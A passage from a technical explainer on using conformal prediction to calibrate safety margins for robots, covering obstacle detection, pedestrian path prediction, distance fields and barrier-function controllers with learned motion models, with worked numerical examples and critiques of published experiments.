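Dixit and colleagues then changed the planner to put ten times as much weight on the remaining distance to the goal. The share of rooms with detection errors rose to 64 percent with the averaged margin and to 2 percent with the worst-case margin. Collisions with the averaged margin fell to 2 percent, so the detection errors must often have been away from the robot's path. A small change to the planner can greatly alter the collision rate of a system whose calibration ignores the choice of path.

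A better detector needs a smaller margin, but the rooms used to improve it can't be reused for calibration. With 200 rooms for further training and 200 for calibration, the margin fell to 0.64 m and the robot reached its goal in 94 percent of rooms. With 300 for training and 100 for calibration, the margin rose to 0.93 m and the success rate dropped to 76 percent. Neither split led to a collision.

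The team also tested a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, in 30 real arrangements of four to eight chairs. None of the chair models had appeared in training or calibration. With the 0.73 m margin obtained from the simulator, the robot was safe in 90 percent of trials. With the averaged margin, now 0.02 m, it made detection errors in every trial and hit a chair in half of them.

The gap between the two methods is large enough to be convincing. The match with the 85 percent target is weaker evidence, since 27 safe trials out of 30 are compatible with a true safety rate from about 73 to 98 percent. The calibration rooms were simulated and held at most five chairs, so their exchangeability with the real rooms is an assumption.

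### A gap that closes

Suppose the warehouse robot is 0.6 m wide and has to pass between two pallets that stand 2 m apart. The detector locates their facing sides exactly, but the robot can't verify this, so it still adds a margin of 0.73 m on each side. That shrinks the gap on its map to 2 − 2 × 0.73 = 0.54 m, which is too narrow for the robot. It drives round the end of the row, which adds 30 m to the route and takes an extra 20 seconds at 1.5 m/s. A margin of 0.65 m would have left a gap of 0.70 m and kept the passage open.

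A second look from a new position may reopen the passage. The detector now places the side of the left pallet 0.15 m further back, so the enlarged box reaches only 0.58 m into the gap. Dixit and colleagues' map marks space as occupied only if it lies inside the enlarged boxes from both views, so the passage is now 0.69 m wide and the robot fits.

Discarding everything outside the overlap of the enlarged boxes is justified because the room's score covers all viewpoints at once. If that score is within the bound, the real pallet lies inside the box from every viewpoint, and therefore inside their overlap. If the guarantee applied to each image separately, every new image would add another chance of cutting away part of a real pallet.

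In the tests with the four-legged robot, the narrow passages were about 1.8 m wide and the margins left about 0.4 m of free space. Boxes leave even less space when the obstacle isn't box-shaped. A box around a curved cave wall, for example, fills much of the tunnel even without a margin. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) instead uses ellipsoids, enlarged until they contain all of an obstacle's measured points with the chosen probability. *SCORE* (Kim and Kim, 2026) replaces simple shapes with a margin on the distance from the nearest perceived surface, so the forbidden region follows the wall.

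Kim and Kim compared the shapes in simulated drone flights through a foggy cave, modeled on a scan of a real one. They calibrated each shape to about the same coverage. The drone reached its goal without touching a wall in 27 of 50 flights with boxes, in 35 with convex hulls (the tightest shapes without dents) and in 49 with the wall-following region. Only two of the flights with boxes had a collision, so most of their failures came from blocked routes. The shape of a margin can therefore matter as much as its size, though all the flights were in one cave with one planner.

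### Margins that depend on the scene

Another way to save space is to vary the margin from place to place. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* trains a small network to do this. For each point on a planned path, the network takes 20 features, such as the width of the passage and the curvature of the path, and outputs a margin. Training penalises a margin that is too small four times as heavily as one that is too large. Calibration then adds the same correction to every margin.

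The tests used five simulated environments and three sensing faults: glass that the laser scanner often missed, hidden obstacles, and drift in the robot's estimated position. Across the environments, the robot succeeded in 78 percent of trials without a calibrated margin, 87.8 percent with a fixed conformal margin and 91.5 percent with the learned one. In the environment with narrow passages, the average path lengthened from 31.4 m to 36.1 m with the fixed margin and to 33.7 m with the learned one.

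The network reduces the margin in clutter and where obstacles are partly hidden. This keeps routes open, but it deserves suspicion because it leaves less room for error where the robot has the least information.

The same idea works for boxes in camera images. The network estimates how uncertain each box's edges are, and calibration multiplies all of these estimates by the same factor. The table gives the results for one detector with a 90 percent target. Width is the average width of the band that should contain a box edge.

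| Images | Coverage, fixed score | Coverage, learned score | Width, fixed score | Width, learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 90.0% | 90.2% | 90.6 pixels | 41.9 pixels |
| BDD100K (driving) | 91.9% | 89.6% | 59.8 pixels | 28.8 pixels |
| Cityscapes (city streets) | 91.2% | 88.7% | 100.0 pixels | 53.8 pixels |

The bands are about half as wide at roughly the same overall coverage, but coverage is 94.2 percent for small objects and only 84.7 percent for large ones, partly because training used a lower target for large objects. An object that looks large in an image is often close, so a robot would usually need higher coverage for large objects than for small ones.

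On the palm-sized computer, the learned score added about 3.5 milliseconds, or 15.9 percent, to the time per image, and the detector still processed 39 images a second. Power use rose from 35 to 38 watts in this test, whereas the paper's summary reports under 30 watts.

Learning the score doesn't in itself break the guarantee, because the finished network was calibrated on separate data in the tests. However, the calibration formulas rank individual path points and boxes, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a whole path or a whole room.

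For image classification, the method also replaces the rank rule with a smoothed version. It averages five neighbouring scores, from three ranks below the required one to one rank above, with slightly different weights. If the scores are evenly spaced, the resulting threshold is almost a full rank too low. A lower threshold reduces coverage, although the paper describes this as conservative. On all five classification datasets, the learned score's coverage fell short of the 90 percent target, ranging from 88.0 to 89.9 percent. In a large calibration set, a difference of one rank would explain little of that shortfall.

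To make the margins less cautious, a team could combine the two approaches by training a score first and then ranking whole rooms by their worst result. Dixit and colleagues suggest building the detector's confidence into the score for the same purpose.

The necessary margin also depends on what the obstacle is, since a robot should stay further from a person than from a sofa. *CoSMO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to compare each obstacle with a growing list of object names. The robot keeps every name that passes a calibrated threshold and applies the largest clearance that any of them requires. On a real four-legged robot, the best-matching name was correct only 58 percent of the time, but the set of kept names included the correct one 90.7 percent of the time, against a target of 90 percent.

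In 2,195 simulated searches for objects, a robot that ignored object types violated a required clearance in 25.5 percent of runs, compared with 9.8 percent for CoSMO. Keeping the same clearance around every object reduced violations slightly further, to 8.9 percent, but the robot completed only 8.7 percent of searches, compared with 13.8 percent with CoSMO. The robot completed the most searches, 18.4 percent, when it chose the single best name, but it violated clearance in 13.1 percent of runs. Wang and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the robot has detected the obstacle and that the obstacle's name is already on the list. If no name passes the threshold, the robot adds no clearance for the object's type, so an unfamiliar hazard may get less room than a familiar one.

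### Hazards that the sensors do not show

Each of these margins surrounds something the sensors have registered. Dixit and colleagues score only visible objects, and Kim and Kim state that conformal prediction cannot certify obstacles the robot hasn't perceived. More calibration data doesn't help, but another sensor can. In Kim and Kim's simulated sensor data, a laser scanner could support a bound in 21 percent of the space close to obstacles and a thermal camera in 44 percent. Together they reached 62 percent in clear air and 37 percent when fog cut visibility to 8 metres.

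An object may also be in full view while the dangerous part of its state is hidden. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studied this with a robot arm and two kitchen tasks. The arm uses a latent world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change as the robot moves. A classifier estimates the chance of failure from these predictions.

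In one task the arm tilts an opaque bottle that may be empty or full of rice. A colour camera shows a spill once it happens but not whether the bottle contains rice. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 20 percent for more than half of the movements that then caused a spill.

Kim and colleagues used these 50 spills as the calibration set, with a target miss rate of 12 percent. The safety score was the highest spill probability predicted during a movement, so a high score meant danger. The rank rule puts the threshold at the sixth lowest of the 50 scores, which gives an average miss rate of 11.8 percent. This threshold was a spill probability of 2 percent for the camera-only model and 24 percent with an added touch sensor on the gripper, which helps distinguish a full bottle from an empty one.

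In new trials, both versions spilled rice in 14 percent of runs with a full bottle, close to the target. With an empty bottle, the camera-only version stopped 82 percent of harmless pours, while the version with touch stopped 40 percent. Calibration made the camera-only robot cautious enough to keep spills near the target, but it couldn't supply the information about the bottle that the camera missed.

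In the other task, the failure could not be fixed by changing the threshold. The arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must lift it before the wax exceeds 72 °C. Colour images may show that wax has melted, but they reveal little about its temperature. The camera-only safety filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. On average it intervened while the wax was still below the limit, but its backup controller had not learned that lifting the pan would help. In a simulated version of the problem, a vehicle looked burnt only after it had left a hot area. The camera-only controller learned to stop inside the area, where the damage never became visible.

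With an infrared camera as a second input, the arm lifted the pan in all 20 trials. Kim and colleagues then trained a version that took only colour images as input but also learned to reconstruct the matching infrared images. This version lifted the pan in all 20 trials too, using the colour camera alone. It stepped in earlier on average than the version with infrared input, and at more variable temperatures, because the colour images still didn't show how hot the wax was. The safety labels also came from the infrared camera. Colour images alone don't reliably show which recorded runs overheated, so a team calibrating a threshold for this task would need an infrared camera during calibration, even if the finished robot worked without one.

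## Keeping clear of pedestrians whose paths are predicted

Because pedestrians move, a robot has to plan around their predicted positions, and prediction errors usually grow the further ahead it looks. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) calibrated a separate safety radius for each future step and built a controller that keeps the robot at least that far from each predicted position. The method works with any predictor and any pattern of walking, but it assumes that the robot knows everyone's current position without error and that the robot's actions don't affect how pedestrians walk.

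### A radius for every future step

The predictor in their tests is a social LSTM. An LSTM is a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps. The social version runs one LSTM for each pedestrian and shares information between them, so each person's predicted path can depend on the others' movements. To predict further ahead, the network uses its own predictions in place of observations, which carries early errors into later steps.

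Lindemann and colleagues calibrate on K recorded scenes. For a prediction made at time t about a later time τ, they measure the distance between each pedestrian's predicted and true positions at τ. The largest distance in each scene is that scene's score. The rank rule turns the K scores into a radius for that pair of times. Before the robot sets off, they repeat this for every pair the controller will need.

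A run is unsafe if even one step is unsafe. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. Lindemann and colleagues therefore give each of the T steps an error rate of α/T, which keeps the chance of an error anywhere in the run to at most α.

The controller uses model predictive control, so it plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again. At each step it observes the pedestrians and predicts their paths. It then searches for the sequence of steering and acceleration commands that minimizes its objective while keeping the robot away from every predicted position by at least the required distance plus the radius for that future step. If the required distance is 0.5 m and the radii are 0.3 m for the next step and 1.1 m for the tenth, the plan must stay at least 0.8 m away at the next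 step and 1.6 m away at the tenth.

Because the robot executes only the first step of each plan, the safety proof requires only the one-step radii. The larger radii for later steps help the robot avoid places it can't get out of. Replanning also makes the robot less cautious, because each new observation replaces an old long-range prediction with a better one. In a simulation with three pedestrians by Lindemann and colleagues, the replanning controller had an average cost of 367.1, compared with 414 for a controller that fixed its whole plan at the start. The cost penalised speed and so, indirectly, long detours.

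### The intersection test

The larger test took place in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A car had to drive through an intersection while four pedestrians with random starting points, destinations and speeds walked across it. Lindemann and colleagues recorded 2,600 scenes and used 1,000 to train the predictor, 1,500 to calibrate the radii and 100 for testing. Each run lasted 30 seconds. The controller replanned twice a second, looked five seconds ahead and had a target error rate of 5 percent.

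In one of the 100 test runs, the car came closer to a pedestrian than the rule allowed. The true positions fell within the one-step radii 99.985 percent of the time, more than the 99.83 percent the method required.

One violation in 100 runs is a good result for the controller, though it is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 5.4 percent. The test also departed from the theorem in several ways. A 30-second run has 60 steps, but Lindemann and colleagues divided α by only 30 because they had too few recordings. Over all 60 steps, the same radii would guarantee 90 percent safety instead of 95. For predictions a given number of steps ahead, they also used the smallest radius found at any point in the run. And because the car in CARLA moved differently from the planner's simple model, they let the planner break the distance rule at a penalty when it found no other solution.

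The guarantee also covers only the moments when the controller checks the distance. If it checks twice a second, a car travelling at 5 m/s moves 2.5 m between checks.

### What it costs to cover a whole run

Dividing α = 0.05 among 20 steps gives each step an error rate of 0.0025, which raises the minimum number of calibration cases, (1−α)/α, from 19 to 399. The minimum is 599 for 30 steps and 1,199 for 60. The CARLA team had 1,500 scenes, so it could have divided α by 60, but every radius would then have been the largest of the 1,500 recorded errors. Dividing by 30 let it use the second largest.

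The union bound holds regardless of how the errors are related, but it makes the radii too large when errors cluster. If the errors at the 20 steps were independent, an error rate of 0.25 percent per step would give 95.1 percent coverage for the whole run, almost exactly the target. But real errors aren't independent. A pedestrian who turns back is off the predicted path at every later step, and the union bound counts this one change of direction many times. In the simulation with three pedestrians, all 20 radii held in 498 of 500 test scenes, or 99.6 percent, although the target was 95 percent.

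Giving each path a single score, as Feliren and colleagues did with navigation runs, avoids this. The score is the largest ratio, over all steps of the recorded path, of the prediction error to the typical error for that step. Applying the rank rule to the K scores gives one multiplier, q, and the radius at each step is q times the typical error. If q is 2.5 and the typical error is 0.1 m after one step and 1 m after twenty, the radii are 0.25 m and 2.5 m. The pedestrian then stays within the radius at every step with a probability of at least 1−α, and 19 recorded paths are enough for α = 0.05.

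The difference remains large with more data. With 399 paths, the union bound sets each radius at the largest error recorded for that step. The single score uses the 20th largest ratio, which a few very unusual pedestrians can't affect. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) builds its margins from a single score of this kind, the largest normalised error over all steps and all coordinates of a pose.

The typical errors have to come from separate data, such as the training set, so that the calibration paths and the new path are treated the same way. Without the typical errors, the last step, where errors are largest, would usually determine the score, and the robot would have to stay about 2.5 m from a pedestrian's predicted position even at the next step.

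The union bound does have the advantage of allowing different error rates at different steps. In *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction*, Liang, Luo and colleagues (2025) assign a confidence to each place and time on a map. This confidence is the share of recorded prediction errors smaller than the distance to the nearest predicted obstacle. A path's total error rate is at most the sum of its steps' shortfalls from 100 percent confidence. A planner can therefore accept lower confidence at a crowded doorway and make up for it with higher confidence in an empty corridor.

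### When no permitted path is left

Large radii can block every route. Suppose the warehouse robot, which is 0.6 m wide, is in a 4 m aisle and a worker is walking towards it down the middle. By keeping right against the shelves, the robot can leave 1.4 m between itself and the worker's predicted position. The rule requires 0.5 m on top of the radius, so the robot can pass only if the radius is at most 0.9 m. The 0.43 m radius for one second ahead leaves room, but a radius of 1 m for two seconds ahead would prevent the robot from passing. Stopping doesn't solve the problem either, because the worker's predicted path leads to where the robot stands.

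Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. The guarantee doesn't cover it, because the theorem of Lindemann and colleagues assumes that the planner finds a permitted plan at every step. In CARLA, the problem of planning the whole run at the start had no solution.

*Safe-Ballbot* (2026) tested a robot that balances on a ball in 30 random scenarios with two obstacles each. When the planner assumed that the obstacles would keep their speed and direction and added no margin, the robot collided in 7 runs. With conformal margins it had no collisions, but it took wider detours. Its median clearance was 28 cm, compared with 13 cm for a planner that knew the obstacles' real future paths. In about 5 percent of replanning steps, no plan satisfied all the constraints, so the planner relaxed one.

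Liang and colleagues instead lower the confidence level until a path exists. This keeps the robot moving but reduces protection in the most crowded situations. It also complicates the guarantee, which holds for a level fixed in advance but not necessarily for one chosen after seeing the predictions.

### Counting only the errors that bring people closer

Some of the blocked space comes from harmless prediction errors. If the predictor places a pedestrian 2 m from the robot and the pedestrian turns out to be 3 m away, the prediction was wrong by at least a metre. This error makes future radii larger, even though the robot had more room than predicted.

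Shin, Lee and Yang (2025), in *Egocentric Conformal Prediction for Safe and Efficient Navigation in Dynamic Cluttered Environments*, count only errors in the dangerous direction. Their score for a place x is

s(x) = max(0, predicted distance from x to the nearest obstacle − actual distance).

In the example, the score is zero. If the pedestrian had turned out to be 1.2 m away, it would be 0.8 m. Errors about people on the far side of the square usually don't affect the score either, because only the distance to the nearest obstacle matters. The score never exceeds the largest plain prediction error. With the same data and error rate, the egocentric method therefore permits every place that the plain method does, and often more.

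This is difficult because every place has its own score and needs its own margin. Shin, Lee and Yang give the robot nine commands, combining three speeds with three turning rates, and calibrate a margin for each sequence of commands it considers. They compute the margins from the most recent observations and adjust them as errors occur. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) introduced this approach to this kind of planner.

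They tested the method with α = 0.1 on the ETH-UCY dataset, which contains recordings of pedestrians in five public places. The baseline was the planner from the 2022 paper, which also adjusts its margins but counts all errors. In the table, "no plan" is the share of steps at which the planner found no permitted plan, and "too close" is the share at which the robot was closer to a pedestrian than the safety distance. Each step lasted 0.4 seconds, and runs ended after 100 steps, or 300 in the university scene.

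| Scene | No plan: all errors | No plan: egocentric | Too close: all errors | Too close: egocentric | Steps to goal: all errors | Steps to goal: egocentric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zara 1 | 49.1% | 18.5% | 4.2% | 3.4% | 91 | 65 |
| Zara 2 | 67.2% | 37.1% | 2.9% | 1.6% | 93 | 96 |
| Hotel | 50.5% | 46.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 81 | 69 |
| ETH | 32.0% | 73.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 79 | 100 |
| University | 34.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% | 9.3% | 300 | 262 |

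The egocentric planner failed to find a plan less often in three scenes and much more often in the other two. In the university scene, the most crowded one, it was the only method that reached the goal in time, but it drove into the middle of the crowd to get there and was trapped for a while. The baseline stayed at the edge and never reached the goal. In the ETH scene, people often first appeared in the data near the middle of the picture, close to the robot, and each appearance made the egocentric score jump. A third method, which uses no prediction regions, spent the smallest share of steps too close to people in every scene except the university, though it was usually slow to reach the goal.

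Most scenes had three runs and the university had only one, so these differences are suggestive at best. The egocentric method's formal guarantee is also very weak. Because the controller chooses among nine commands, the proof adds up nine error rates. At α = 0.1, it guarantees only that the robot keeps its distance in at least 10 percent of steps in the long run, provided there is a permitted plan at every step. Shin, Lee and Yang argue that the nine errors mostly occur together, which would explain why the robot did far better in practice.

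### A bound on the whole distance field

The nine error rates add up because the controller chooses where to go after seeing the margins. A planner picks the best-looking of many candidate paths, and a place can look good because the prediction there is too optimistic. A bound that holds with 90 percent probability at each place separately may therefore hold less often at the place the planner picks.

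Shin, Ra and Yang (2026), in *From Prediction Uncertainty to Conformalized Distance Fields for Safe Motion Planning*, calibrate a lower bound on the whole predicted distance field, a map that gives the distance from every point to the nearest obstacle. With the chosen probability, the real distance is at least as large as the bound everywhere at once. When this holds, any path that respects the bound is safe, however many others the planner considered.

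Calibrating a field is practical, even though it has a value at every point, because the differences between predicted and real fields vary in only a few ways, and these stay roughly the same over time. Shin, Ra and Yang use principal component analysis to find a few basic patterns that can be combined in varying amounts to reproduce most of the recorded differences. Each recorded difference then reduces to a short list of numbers, one for each pattern. They calibrate a region for these numbers in advance and translate it back into a bound on the field. While the robot moves, the method updates only a short list of numbers, so the computing time hardly depends on how many obstacles there are.

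In the hardest test, a simulated quadrotor flew among up to 280 moving obstacles with α = 0.1. The planner reached goals in cases where the egocentric method and other conformal methods became too cautious or too slow. The benchmark site Wizwand lists a collision rate of 2.3 for this test, presumably in percent. For the pedestrian recordings, it lists 4.5 in the hotel scene, 17.4 in the university scene and 19.1 in Zara 1. If those are percentages too, dense crowds remain a problem for this method as well.

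### When people react to the robot

The pedestrians replayed from the ETH-UCY recordings kept to their recorded paths even if the robot was in the way. Real pedestrians react to the robot, which brings back the problem that a plan can change the behaviour it was calibrated on.

One response is to calibrate on people who react to the robot. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, simulate how people would move if the robot carried out its current plan, and compute the radii from the prediction errors in those simulations. The quality of the radii therefore depends on how realistic the simulated people are. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object that the method's guarantee applies only once the plan and the radii have stopped changing, which may never happen. Wang et al. (2026) make the vehicle's planned commands an input to the pedestrian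 predictor, so the predicted path changes with the plan. They then widen the margin to cover the change in people's behaviour between calibration and use.

In Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' own method, published in November 2025, a short calculation gives the size of each small change of plan. Let r be the current radius and q the radius that the latest recordings call for. The next radius, r′, must be at least q plus the allowance for people's reactions, which the method assumes to be at most κ times the change in radius, where κ is a fixed number. If the radius is shrinking, the smallest safe choice satisfies

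r′ = q + κ(r − r′), which gives r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

In a test with drones, κ was 0.6 and the first radius was 8 m. Based on the first recordings, the required radius was about 1.31 m, so the next radius was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 m. By the fifth update, the radius had fallen to 1.02 m.

The number κ combines two assumptions, that people's paths shift only in proportion to the robot's commands and that the commands shift only in proportion to the radius. The second can fail even when people behave predictably. For example, if a slightly smaller radius lets a car pass in front of a pedestrian instead of behind, the best plan changes abruptly. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also offer a version that drops the second assumption and searches for a radius large enough for the plan that results from it. This takes more computing because the planner has to solve its problem again for every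 radius it tries.

The formula above requires κ to be below 1, but the proof that the radius eventually settles requires it to be below one third. The proof therefore doesn't cover the drone test, although the radius did settle there.

The clearest evidence comes from a simulation of a car and a pedestrian. The pedestrian moves away more strongly as the car gets closer, but the predictor does not model this reaction. The target error rate was 10 percent, and the car drove each plan 1,000 times before the next update. The radius shrank from a large initial value to about 0.78 and stayed there. Coverage met the target throughout, and the car's route improved on the planner's objective.

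Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues then removed the allowance and used the latest q as the next radius. In the early rounds, the share of pedestrians who stayed within the radius for the whole run fell almost to zero, probably because the first plan kept the car so far away that the pedestrian hardly reacted. The recordings therefore gave a small radius, the next plan brought the car much closer, and the pedestrian moved further than in any recording. Two other versions, which calibrated only once, used a radius of about 0.54 and also lost almost all coverage.

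Lost coverage doesn't always mean danger. This pedestrian leaves the predicted path by moving away from the car, and the egocentric score doesn't count that kind of error. A pedestrian who reacts by stepping into the road would be a harder test.

The amount of data is another obstacle outside a simulator, since 20 rounds of 1,000 runs require 20,000 crossings. Each recalibration also has a 5 percent chance of giving a radius that is too small. Over 19 updates, the chance that at least one radius is too small could be as high as 95 percent, so the guarantee is useful for any one round but very weak for all the rounds together.

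In the drone test, one drone flew among five others, with 200 runs per round. It never collided, and its score for progress towards the goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68 as the radius shrank. But the simpler methods had no collisions either, and the other five drones had learned to avoid collisions during training, so their behaviour changed little when the plan changed. The test therefore can't show whether the allowance was necessary.

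The drone test also handled the five neighbours less carefully than the theory requires. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calculated a radius for each neighbour separately and used the largest, intending it to cover all five at once. This radius covers each neighbour with a probability of at least 90 percent, but the union bound guarantees only a 50 percent probability of covering all five together. Scoring each run by its worst-predicted neighbour, as Lindemann and colleagues did with pedestrians, would have guaranteed 90 percent for the whole group.

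## Controlling a robot whose learned motion model is imperfect

A robot can hit an obstacle if it doesn't move as planned, even when the plan keeps the right distance from every obstacle. Planners predict the effect of each command with a motion model, which engineers often fit to recorded data instead of deriving it from physics. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (Hsu and Tsukamoto, 2025) uses conformal prediction to bound the error of such a model, and builds the bound into the rule that determines which commands the robot may carry out.

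### Scoring the model over a whole run

Let x be the robot's state, such as its position and speed, and u the command. The motion model f̂(x, u) predicts how fast each part of the state will change. The true rate of change, f(x, u), has no known formula, but engineers can measure it along a recorded run. The model error is Δ(x, u) = f(x, u) − f̂(x, u).

Each calibration run lasts T seconds and gets one score, the largest error at any moment:

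s = max ‖Δ(x(t), u(t))‖ for t between 0 and T,

where the bars stand for the length of the vector. The rank rule turns the K scores into a bound q. With a probability of at least 1−α, the model error in a new run of the same kind stays within q from start to finish.

The score is harder to measure on a real robot than in a simulator, because a simulator gives exact rates of change and a robot has to estimate them from noisy sensor readings. Hsu and Tsukamoto assume noise-free calibration data. The score also combines errors in metres per second with errors in metres per second squared, so the size of the margin depends on the choice of units.

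### Conditions on every command

A control barrier function turns a safe region into a condition on each command. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive inside the region and negative outside. For a robot that must stay behind a line, h can be the distance to the line. If the motion model were exact, the controller could permit every command that satisfies

∇h(x) · f̂(x, u) ≥ −γ h(x).

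The left side is the predicted rate of change of h. The gradient ∇h describes how h responds to each part of the state, and γ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The value of h may fall quickly far from the boundary, only slowly near it, and not at all on it, so h never drops below zero.

With an imperfect model, h can fall faster than predicted, by up to ‖∇h‖ times the model error. Hsu and Tsukamoto add this amount to the requirement, with q in place of the unknown error:

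∇h(x) · f̂(x, u) ≥ −γ h(x) + ‖∇h(x)‖ q.

As long as the error stays within q, the true rate of change satisfies the original condition. A run that starts in the safe region then stays there for T seconds with probability at least 1−α.

A control Lyapunov function does the same for settling at a target. It is a function V that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, so a steady fall in V shows that the system is settling. For a pendulum balanced upright, V grows with the tilt and the swing speed. The condition with the margin is

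∇V(x) · f̂(x, u) ≤ −c V(x) − ‖∇V(x)‖ q,

which makes V shrink at least as fast as e^(−ct). In Hsu and Tsukamoto's pendulum test, c was 0.5 and V started at 1.3, so after five seconds it had to be below about 0.11.

Close to the target, this condition conflicts with the proof's requirement that the control law have no jumps. Suppose the robot has a single position x, with the model ẋ = u (the dot means rate of change) and V = x². Just to either side of the target, the command must be at least q towards it, so the command has to jump where x crosses the target.

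Usually many commands satisfy the barrier condition. The controller picks the one closest to the one an ordinary controller would have chosen, so it acts as a safety filter.

### A robot approaching a wall

Suppose the warehouse robot drives straight towards a wall and must not cross a line in front of it. Let x be its distance to the line and v the commanded speed towards it, so that the model is ẋ = −v. With h = x, the gradient is 1, and the conditions become

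v ≤ γx without the margin, and v ≤ γx − q with it.

If γ = 1 per second and q = 0.2 m/s, then one metre from the line the margin lowers the permitted speed from 1 m/s to 0.8 m/s. The permitted speed reaches zero 0.2 m from the line, so the robot stops there if the model is exact.

Suppose the floor slopes and the robot always rolls 0.2 m/s faster than commanded. Without the margin, its real speed is x + 0.2, and starting from 1 m it crosses the line after about 1.8 seconds. With the margin, the extra 0.2 m/s is cancelled and the real speed is x, so the robot slows down as it approaches and never crosses. In the last 20 cm, the controller has to command a reverse speed to counter the slope. A robot that can't reverse would have no permitted command there, so the theorem, which requires one in every state, would not apply.

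A larger γ lets the robot approach faster but requires stronger brakes. In this example, the robot has to decelerate at γ times its speed. At 1.5 m/s with γ = 1, it has to decelerate at 1.5 m/s², which is the most its brakes can deliver.

### Four simulated systems

Hsu and Tsukamoto tested the method on four standard control problems, all in simulation. They fitted the models with SINDy, an algorithm that builds equations from a list of candidate terms.

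| System | Task | Condition | Horizon | α | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | balance upright | Lyapunov | 5 s | 0.10 | 0.196 |
| Car following another | keep a one-second gap | barrier | 5 s | 0.05 | 0.102 |
| Car at a constant 1 m/s | steer round an obstacle | barrier (neural network) | 10 s | 0.10 | 0.554 |
| Pole on a cart | balance upright | Lyapunov (neural network) | 5 s | 0.05 | 0.144 |

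In all four tests, the controllers with the margin stayed within their bounds, while the same designs without it did not. Without the margin, for example, the trailing car got too close to the car ahead, and the steering car hit the obstacle. Hsu and Tsukamoto plot the trajectories but don't report failure rates. The pendulum and car-following tests had 30 runs each, and even 30 successes out of 30 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5 percent. The tests therefore show that the margin helps, but they can't confirm that the failure rate met its target.

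The margin's effect varied widely. The model for the car following another had only linear terms, so it couldn't reproduce resistance that grows with the square of speed. Even so, with γ = 2 the margin added only about 7 cm to a gap of 15 m. For the steering car, the error bound was more than half its speed.

Training the neural networks penalises states where the condition fails, but may not remove all of them. Hsu and Tsukamoto propose calibrating again on runs of the finished controller to bound the largest shortfall. If that bound were 0.05 m/s in the wall example, the robot could still end up almost 5 cm past the line. They acknowledge that the second bound guarantees safety only if the robot starts with enough room to absorb the shortfall.

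### When the margin changes the motion

The guarantee covers one run of T seconds. An hour of driving contains 720 five-second stretches, and at α = 0.05 the model error could exceed the bound in 36 of them on average, even if every stretch resembled the calibration runs. The guarantee also requires the initial states and commands to come from the same distribution as in calibration.

The condition on commands is hard to meet because the margin is meant to change the commands, just as a car's safety radius changes its route around a pedestrian. Hsu and Tsukamoto allow different controllers in different runs but assume that the scores remain exchangeable. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) object in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* that exchangeability can normally hold only if the controller is fixed in advance, which is impossible when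 the controller depends on q.

Their counterexample has a position x that must stay at zero or above. The model is ẋ = u, but the true motion is ẋ = −(1 + x)u, so the robot moves in the opposite direction from the one the model predicts. The model error is (2 + x) times the size of the command. The calibration runs start at positions between 0 and 1 and apply a constant command of −0.3 for two seconds. Because the true motion is reversed, this command moves the robot away from the boundary, and every run is safe.

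At α = 0.1 the margin is 1.34. With γ = 0.5, the new controller must keep u at or above 1.34 − 0.5x, so it begins with a command of at least 0.84, and the robot moves toward the boundary. The error exceeds the margin from the start, and every run leaves the safe region within 1.2 seconds. The share of safe runs falls from 100 percent to zero, and a larger margin would drive the robot out faster.

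Any test drive would reveal a reversed motor, but the example proves that safe calibration runs and a correctly computed margin are not enough. Hsu and Tsukamoto suggest giving more weight to calibration runs that resemble the new conditions, which weakens the guarantee. Weighting can't help here because the old and new scores don't overlap, so any weighting that gives a finite margin reduces the guaranteed coverage to zero.

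In less extreme cases, the error can exceed the bound without causing harm. Suppose the warehouse robot always moves 20 percent faster than commanded, and the team calibrates at speeds up to 0.5 m/s, so q is 0.1 m/s. At a distance of 1.1 m, the new controller permits 1 m/s, and the error at that speed is 0.2 m/s, twice the bound. The robot still stops before the line because the error shrinks as it slows down.

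Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles. They ran 20 rounds, each with 200 calibration runs and 500 test runs, and aimed for the error to stay within the margin in at least 90 percent of runs. The table gives the results of the last round.

| Margin | Size | Error within margin | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 26.2% |
| Calibrated once | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
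| Latest q in each round | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Latest q plus an allowance | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

The margin calibrated once fell far short of its coverage target, but no run was unsafe. Calibrating once was enough on a version of Hsu and Tsukamoto's pendulum with a cruder model. The error stayed within the margin in 98 percent of runs, and the pendulum met its stability bound in every run, compared with 36 percent of runs without a margin.

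The allowance in the last row is the one the same group used for pedestrians who react to a robot. Here κ limits how much the model error can change for each unit of change in the margin. If new runs call for a margin q larger than the current margin r, the next one must overshoot:

r′ = (q − κr)/(1 − κ).

If κ = 0.3, the current margin is 0.2 m/s and the new requirement is 0.27 m/s, the next margin is 0.3 m/s. The extra 0.03 m/s above the requirement covers the error that raising the margin may cause.

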